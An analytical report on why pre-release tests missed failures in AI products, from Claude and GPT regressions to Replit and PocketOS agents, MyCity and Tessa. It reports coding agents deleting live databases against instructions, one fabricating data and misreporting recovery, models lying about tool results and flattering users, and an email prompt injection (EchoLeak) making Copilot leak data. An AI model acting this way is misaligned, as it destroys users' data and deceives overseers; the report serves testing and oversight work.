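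OpenAI decided to launch the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test might not have changed that decision. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings as one of its measures in A/B tests. If people tend to reward flattery, adding a million users would have made the result more precise but still misleading. The test needed a different measure, such as whether the model pushed back when a user described a bad plan.

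The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the model was human judgement. It planned an extra testing phase with volunteers for some launches.

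### The server bugs behind Claude's bad answers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

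The routing bug affected few requests at first, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic sent more short conversations to servers meant for very long ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the bug affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. It affected less than 0.0004% of requests made through Google's Vertex AI cloud service, so a customer's exposure depended heavily on where it bought access.

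Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try changes by hand and release them to a small group of users first. None of these checks revealed that Claude's performance had degraded. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". For instance, a coding agent may write a broken line, see the error message and repair it. It then passes the test, even though the repair makes the user wait longer.

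An average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a bug on some servers affects 1% of requests and lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only to 79.8%, a change that a benchmark is unlikely to reveal. But a customer whose requests keep reaching the faulty servers sees twice as many failures as before.

One of the bugs was especially hard to reproduce. As a model writes, software picks each next piece of text from the options the model rates most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those options. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain settings and when the server was processing certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

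Users noticed Claude's performance problems first, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that these initially looked like normal variation. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't easily examine the bad answers they needed to find the bugs.

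Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, lists one bug as lasting from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had found all the root causes by 12 September. In the log, it thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Anthropic replaced an approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

### Three changes to Claude Code

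In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of worse results. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. These changes are closer to the retailer's situation than a server bug is, because any company that builds on a model can change a setting, ordinary code or a system prompt.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default **reasoning effort** from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and at high it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that medium effort had scored slightly lower in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and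 the company reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to save time and money when users returned to sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but because of a bug, it kept doing so on every later turn. The agent continued working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly.

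The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product) and employees' own use of Claude Code. It appeared only after a long pause, which tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One existed only inside Anthropic, and the other hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

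Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on the Opus 4.7 model and could read the related code repositories, but not when it ran on the older Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the postmortem gives no figure for false alarms. Anthropic didn't release Opus 4.7 until three weeks after the bug.

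On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After complaints, Anthropic investigated by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

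A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of 500 tasks. Two runs of the same version would differ by three percentage points or more about 30% of the time. A team would need about 3,700 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't give the size of its test sets, so the original tests may have been too small or may have contained the wrong kinds of task.

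InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three issues. That is slightly overstated, because the tests of reasoning effort did find a small loss, but Anthropic accepted it and misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Her evidence came from real work, including the long sessions that tests rarely reproduce.

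Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact public version. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to release more gradually any changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It credited users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

### The coding agent that deleted files

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the models, had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. Other users reported similar losses, including a company's live database.

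OpenAI had tested for destructive actions before releasing GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a safety evaluation in which the model had to finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites, but matched it on a measure that also required completing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them.

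Another test gave a clearer warning. OpenAI had Sol continue past coding sessions by its own staff and compared the results with GPT-5.5's. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one real session inside the company, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others. OpenAI judged that such behaviour was still rare, released the model and advised users to supervise it, particularly on long tasks.

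Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the most common cause of the deletions was a mistake involving $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's main folder (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redirect $HOME to a temporary folder and deleted the real main folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to their computers without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

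OpenAI had predicted that Sol would take more liberties with its instructions, which doesn't exactly match the failure Sottiaux described, a slip in carrying out a command. But OpenAI had known for months that coding agents could delete the wrong files. In its card for the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI warned that a request as simple as "clean the folder" could hide dangerous commands. In a post on the company's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student using a GPT-5.4 model described losing 700 GB of files after asking Codex to tidy one project.

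The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of only "a handful" of cases in which the model deleted users' files, and called them extremely rare. A test of a few hundred ordinary cleanup tasks would probably have missed such a rare failure. A better test would recreate the dangerous conditions on a disposable computer, giving the model full access and temporary folders to remove. OpenAI could also block the deletion command even if no test had produced the failure. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists stronger automated checks on risky deletions among the company's later fixes.

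### Four causes

The table sorts the best-documented failures by cause. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Failure | Why the tests did not stop it | What could have caught it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | No release test for it, and OpenAI overruled the testers' doubts | A sycophancy test on the combined update |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | The tests didn't reflect live routing | Little before launch, because traffic changes made it worse later |
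| Faulty text selection in Claude | The tests were too narrow | A comparison of the fast and exact methods under many settings |
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | The tests found a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | A trial of the new default with some users |
| Lost reasoning after an idle hour | No test covered several turns after a pause, and staff used different versions | A conventional code test with a simulated clock |
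| Length limit in Claude Code | The tests were too narrow | The broader evaluations that Anthropic ran afterwards |
| Files deleted by GPT-5.6 | The overwriting test was too narrow, and OpenAI accepted a broader warning | Cleanup tasks on a disposable computer with full access |

When **no test exists** for a failure, the important question is whether anyone could have known to write one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, but OpenAI took months to trace the increase to a "Nerdy" personality, whose reward signal favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

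Nobody could reasonably have written a test for the goblin habit in advance. But once employees knew about it, they noticed it as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. By contrast, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the April 2025 update. They could have written a test for it, but the release process didn't include one.

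A narrow test is harder to spot than a missing one because it produces a reassuring result. For Claude Code, "no regressions" meant only that none had appeared in the chosen evaluations. The length limit also caused harm when combined with other prompt changes, just as GPT-4o's changes had looked fine separately. A team therefore has to test the combination that customers will get, as well as each change on its own.

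**Differences between the tested and public versions** had also been a problem at OpenAI. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team, describes an investigation into complaints that Codex had got worse. The team had not immediately noticed a decline in their own use or in their main product metrics. They moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. They found no single large cause but several smaller ones, including a bug that made the model change language in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

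The investigation still missed at least one fault. In January 2026, Fitch, an outside developer, reported a problem with how Codex ran other programs and traced it to a version from 1 October 2025. The problem appeared only in release builds, which OpenAI ships to users, and only on computers with certain settings. The retailer could make a similar mistake by testing its assistant from employees' accounts, which have only recent orders and complete addresses.

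OpenAI's decision to overrule its expert testers is easier to criticise now that their warning has proved right. Its postmortem doesn't reveal how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they felt that way about half of all updates, their doubts would be a poor guide to which ones were bad, and stopping each time would hold back many good ones. A sensible middle course would be to turn a vague doubt into a specific test. When testers felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was off, OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and had people compare how the old and new versions responded to bad ideas.

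Very few of these failures were missed just because testing started too late. The idle-session bug is the strongest argument for early automated testing. A test run in CI on every change could start a session, move a simulated clock forward by an hour, send three messages and check that the later reasoning was still there. But somebody would have had to think of sending more than one message after the pause.

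The length limit was tested for weeks, so it needed broader tests more than earlier ones. A sycophancy test could have started early, but clean results for each change on its own would not have been enough. About three weeks after Claude's routing bug first appeared, a traffic change made it worse.

### What the quality failures say about safety

Anthropic's two postmortems describe quality problems, such as bad code that wastes a developer's time. Neither attributes an increase in dangerous answers to the bugs, so they are not evidence of how often safety tests fail. They do show ways any test can fail. For example, if employees test a different version of a product from the one the public uses, they may miss a coding bug that appears only in the public version, or not notice that a safety filter is switched off there.

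Users are also much better at finding some failures than others. A programmer notices when an agent forgets what it is doing and has good reason to complain. Someone who tricks an agent into granting a refund has little reason to report it. A person whom a chatbot flatters into a bad decision may not notice the failure, and may even give the answer a thumbs-up.

A safety failure can last for months when nobody has a reason to report it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February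 2026 risk report.

Anthropic afterwards had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the harm may have been small. But the filters were off for eleven months, while OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update within days. Anthropic could have found the gap on the first day with a simple test, by sending a forbidden request through every route into the model and checking that the filter blocked it.

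### Failures that never reach a postmortem

Published postmortems are a selected sample, like the published vulnerabilities in the studies of code scanners. They cover failures that got past the tests, attracted attention and were serious enough for a company to explain in public. Outsiders might read much the same postmortems whether a company's tests caught 95% of serious failures or only half, so we can't use postmortems to work out what share of failures the tests catch.

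A failure caught before release occasionally becomes public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Such announcements are too rare to offset the public examples of failures that tests missed, and they usually concern whole models. People outside a company rarely hear about a system prompt that failed its tests and never went live.

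The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. Anthropic said the discovery that filters were missing raised the likelihood of similar undiscovered problems. Companies also write these accounts themselves and have reasons to present their decisions favorably. For example, Anthropic said it cleared old reasoning from idle sessions to make them faster to resume and cheaper for users, but InfoQ quotes a reader who suspected that the real aim was to cut Anthropic's costs. Outsiders can check the dates and some of the symptoms, but they can't rerun the internal tests or read the discussions that led to a launch.

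## What went wrong in products built on another company's model?

Outsiders learn about failures in these products mostly from journalists, auditors, tribunals and security researchers, who rarely see a company's test records. Six incidents between 2023 and 2026 left enough evidence to suggest where the fault came from. In the table, "none public" means that no record of a relevant test has been published, though the company may have tested a great deal.

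| Product | What happened | Likely origin of the fault | Who noticed | Earlier tests on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot | Dieting tips, May 2023 | The vendor added generative AI in 2022 | A consultant who tried it | A randomised trial of an older version |
| DPD's parcel chatbot | Swearing, January 2024 | An update, according to DPD | A customer | None public |
| MyCity, New York City's business chatbot | Advice to break the law, March 2024 | Probably present at launch in September 2023 | Journalists | A one-page summary of a 2023 test |
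| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A flaw that exposed private data, January 2025 | The connection to email and documents | Outside researchers | None public |
| Replit's coding agent | Deleted a live database, July 2025 | The agent's access to live data | The customer | None public |
| Cursor's coding agent at PocketOS | Deleted a live database and its backups, April 2026 | Permissions and the design of the backups | The customer | None public |

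### Products that changed after testing

Tessa went through a more demanding test than most chatbots do. Researchers designed it to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial of whether Tessa reduced concerns about weight and shape in women at high risk. According to MDedge, 352 women used the chatbot and 348 were on a waiting list. That version of Tessa chose from a limited set of prewritten replies.

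A company called Cass ran Tessa for NEDA as a free service, and in 2022 it added a feature that used generative AI to write new replies. After that change, the trial's results no longer described the product people were using. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder says the change was part of NEDA's contract, but NEDA's chief executive says Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

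In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Its reply mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for more detail, it suggested a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day and said she could lose one to two pounds a week. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and it took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on 30 May.

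Any first list of tests for such a product should include Maxwell's opening question. But to catch the problem, a tester would also have had to ask the follow-up, and whoever judged the answer would have had to know that common weight-loss advice can be dangerous for these users. A general-purpose safety filter would probably not have blocked the answer.

The vendor's change may not explain all of Tessa's bad replies. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. Cass's founder says those words came from the prewritten part of the chatbot, but a psychologist who helped lead the original project denies that her team wrote them. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based. It cites an exchange in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and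 had no friends, and Tessa encouraged them to "keep on recognising your great qualities".

A trial can miss replies like that one because it measures how participants fare on average, and a product can help most of its users while answering a few of them badly. The October complaint was a chance to test for such replies. Cass removed the wording quickly, but tests for diet advice, run on the generative feature as well, would have had a fair chance of exposing what Maxwell found.

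The failure at DPD, a parcel company, was much less serious. In January 2024 a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, asked its chatbot for a haiku about "how useless DPD are". The chatbot wrote one and also swore at him. The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* reports that his screenshots drew more than a million views. The chatbot's replies embarrassed the company but put nobody in danger, so this is better classed as a quality failure than a safety failure.

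DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot and blamed a system update made the day before its statement. In Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*, the company says it had used AI in its chat "successfully for a number of years". The update may have caused the problem, which would make it a regression, or the weakness may have been older and nobody had asked for a rude poem before. DPD's statement doesn't explain what the update changed, so we can't tell which happened. Sending Beauchamp's requests to the previous version would have settled the question.

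In both cases the change came from outside the team that first built the product. The retailer's assistant could change in the same way if its supplier altered a filter or replaced the base model. Tests that run only when the retailer's own developers edit something would not run after such a change.

### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

In September 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service and used the city's web pages to answer business owners' questions. The following March, two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it about labour and housing law. THE CITY (2024) reported that the chatbot said businesses could refuse cash and take a share of their workers' tips, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal in New York, though landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases.

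None of these questions involved a trick. An employment lawyer could have written several dozen like them, with correct answers, in an afternoon. Officials had also seen the danger. At a panel that same month, the city's small business commissioner mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information, and said, "That can't happen to government." Another panelist, the co-founder of a firm that worked on the tool, said the team would work through concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down".

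The city kept the chatbot online and displayed a more prominent warning on its page not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The model's instructions apparently didn't include a matching warning.

In September 2024 the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told the city council that staff had checked every conversation in which someone asked one of the reported questions, and had found few other bad answers. He also said the city had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 that summer, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). This search was a sensible way to measure a known problem, but it could not uncover illegal advice on subjects the journalists hadn't tried. By September more than 19,000 people had used the chatbot, according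 to *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

The best evidence about the city's own tests comes from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When the auditors recommended red teaming, the technology office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether the testers had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers, or how often they had tested. So the city tested the chatbot in the year it launched, but the audit doesn't establish whether that was before the public could use it.

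The auditors also tried the chatbot themselves. It refused to answer a question about business waste, then answered it in detail when they asked again. It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but a full one about a "5 year old kid". In its reply, included in the full audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the city said staff reviewed the chatbot's responses every week, but the weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses. A reviewer who reads each answer once will rarely notice inconsistency, because finding it requires asking the same question several times and comparing the answers.

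The city and the auditors could not agree on the chatbot's accuracy. The city put it at 95% to 99%, while the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors used the number of questions people had asked, instead of the smaller number the city had recorded for its own calculation. The city's rate also left out answers its staff had marked "room for improvement".

The auditors and the city were even further apart on user feedback. In July and August 2025, 70 people rated an answer and 50 of them disliked it, which the auditors reported as 71% negative. The city divided negative ratings by all answers and got about 2.25%. Fifty complaints among roughly 2,200 questions is close to that figure, so both may have been counting the same complaints. Neither percentage measures accuracy. People who rate an answer are probably more annoyed than average, and a shop owner who is confidently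 told that something convenient but illegal is allowed has no reason to click "thumbs down".

Even the city's figure of 95% accuracy would not have been very reassuring. The chatbot would still have answered about 110 of those 2,200 questions wrongly, and the percentage doesn't distinguish errors about rubbish collection from errors about tenants' rights. For a safety evaluation, the retailer would do better to score dangerous subjects separately, with a much stricter error limit for each.

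The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, more than 22 months after the first article about its illegal advice. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and wanted to save money. A test before launch could have found the wrong answers, but the city's response after March 2024 suggests the city might have launched the chatbot anyway, with a disclaimer.

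The Air Canada case, often cited as a warning about LLMs, may not involve one. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The web page linked in the reply said they could not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

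Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a person could easily have scripted the reply. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but didn't discuss testing, so the decision doesn't show whether Air Canada tested the chatbot and missed the error or never tested that answer.

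The case does suggest a simple test for any product, whatever technology it uses. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, so a tester could have caught the error by reading both. The retailer could use an LLM judge to compare each answer about refunds with the policy page it cites, and repeat the comparison whenever the policy changes.

### Failures that needed tools or outside documents

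Replit's coding agent could do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. According to *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code, deleted a live database and made up data to hide the error. Fortune (2025) adds that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore the data, which he recovered by hand.

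Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. NDTV reports that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because, unlike a prompt telling the agent to be careful, it works whatever the model does. It also suggests that the fault dates from the design stage, when somebody could have asked why an agent that was still building an application had access to its live data.

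Nine months later, something very similar happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That volume held the live database and the backups. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

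The deletion took a single call to Railway's systems and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, criticised the model but put more blame on the systems around it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he said that Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting the volume, that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and that the access tokens (digital keys) had permissions broad enough for the agent to reach from one environment into another.

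Anthropic's model, Cursor's agent, Railway's storage and PocketOS's own setup all contributed to this failure. Each part could have passed its maker's tests. PocketOS was in the best position to test the combination, but only if it knew what the tokens allowed. It could have checked this without a language model, by writing a short script to list everything a token could delete.

Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports. Such a delay would have limited the harm even if every test had missed the fault. The two cases show that a written instruction is a poor last safeguard for a live database. They don't show how often agents ignore instructions, because agents that obey don't make the news.

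EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that Microsoft built on OpenAI's models and that can read a user's emails and documents before answering. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could use an email to make Copilot pass on private data, without the recipient clicking anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May. The researchers published their findings in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 on a standard scale and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

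This is the same kind of attack as the hidden instruction in the retailer's receipt, so tests of the model alone could have covered only part of it. A short list of ordinary questions, which would have been enough to expose MyCity's faults, would not have revealed this one. The researchers also described their technique as new, so tests using known attacks might have missed it too.

There is no public account of whether Microsoft's red team tried this sort of attack on Copilot before release, so outsiders can't tell whether the test was missing, too narrow or never planned. The flaw remained for about four months after Microsoft learned of it, so finding it earlier would have helped only if Microsoft had also fixed it before launch.

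### What incident databases can show about timing

Incident databases collect cases like these, mostly from the press, and are useful for finding failures that recur. Anyone designing a coding agent in 2026 could have found the Replit case and based a test on it. The databases are much less useful for working out when a fault entered a product or who could have caught it.

Entries are usually dated by the harm or the news coverage. For Tessa, that would be May 2023, although the vendor's change and the first recorded complaint both date from 2022. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) is more helpful because its summary mentions the software update, but it repeats the company's explanation, which nobody outside DPD has been able to check.

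Errors can also remain in an incident database after better information comes out. The OECD entry on Replit refers to "permanent data loss", though Lemkin got the data back. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss but not that Railway later recovered the data. The OECD labels these summaries as AI-generated.

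Published accounts can also get the date of an incident wrong. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news article that dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026". That day was a Saturday, and Crane's post of 25 April dates the deletion to the previous afternoon. A one-day error hardly matters for PocketOS, but it could reverse the apparent order of cause and effect for DPD, where the update and the failure were about a day apart.

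A larger problem is that the databases are more likely to include failures that people want to publicize. Beauchamp's haiku was funny and easy to share. If the retailer's assistant paid 300 fraudulent refunds, both the retailer and the fraudsters would have good reasons to keep quiet. Like AI companies' postmortems, the databases also leave out almost every failure that testers caught before release.

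The entries also don't show how many products were in use or how many conversations they handled. If recorded incidents doubled in a year, it could be because the products became less safe, twice as many companies launched one, or journalists became more interested. The totals mix different kinds of harm. The OECD counts the DPD case, in which a chatbot wrote a rude poem, as an incident partly because it damaged the company's reputation, so it appears in the same list as a case where a database was deleted.

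The OECD's summaries of the DPD, Replit and PocketOS cases don't mention any tests before the failure. That is weak evidence about whether the companies tested, because reporters seldom have access to test records and the OECD's automated summaries can only use what reporters wrote. Reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act may eventually contain more about testing, but only for high-risk products.

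For research on timing, an entry would need at least the dates when the fault entered the product, when anyone first noticed it and when the company fixed it, along with the last relevant test before release. For MyCity, most of these dates happen to be public. The chatbot launched in September 2023, journalists exposed its illegal advice six months later, and the city took almost two more years to switch it off.

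## Can tests before release predict how often a product will fail afterwards?

In 2026, OpenAI forecast how often several ChatGPT models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with real conversations. This is better evidence of how well tests predict failures than incident reports, which rarely include a forecast made before release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but one forecast was off by a factor of 21. The method can't measure very rare failures, and it needs past conversations, which a new product doesn't have.

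### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It takes a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An LLM judge checks the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. If it finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts the same rate for GPT-5.4 after release. A separate automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

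The researchers then freeze the forecasts and the judge's instructions. After the release, they run the same judge on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results. A few are closer to quality failures, such as asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

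The simulation replaces only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses this set in its published safety reports. The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

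A behaviour's real rate changed by at least 1.5 times in only 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts. In three of the six cases that the difficult prompts failed to predict correctly, they had drawn no extremist content from either model and so gave no direction. In the other ten cases, they were right seven times. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

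Tests that use difficult prompts can mislead about how often a product will fail after release, because testers choose prompts that made an earlier model fail. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of these prompts that got the model to help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, but the rate in real conversations fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies.

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so any sensible method would rank them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between predicted and real rates, only slightly higher than the correlation of about 0.87 between GPT-5.2's real rates and GPT-5.4's.

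These examples show some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
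| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools. The real rate more than tripled, and someone who assumed no change would have missed the increase.

### What the forecasts got wrong

Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would not change. The simulation came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, with no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates were more stable. A company can't use this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, because it learns which rates have changed only after the release.

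The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's real rate, which suggested a large improvement, but the behaviour became more than three times as common.

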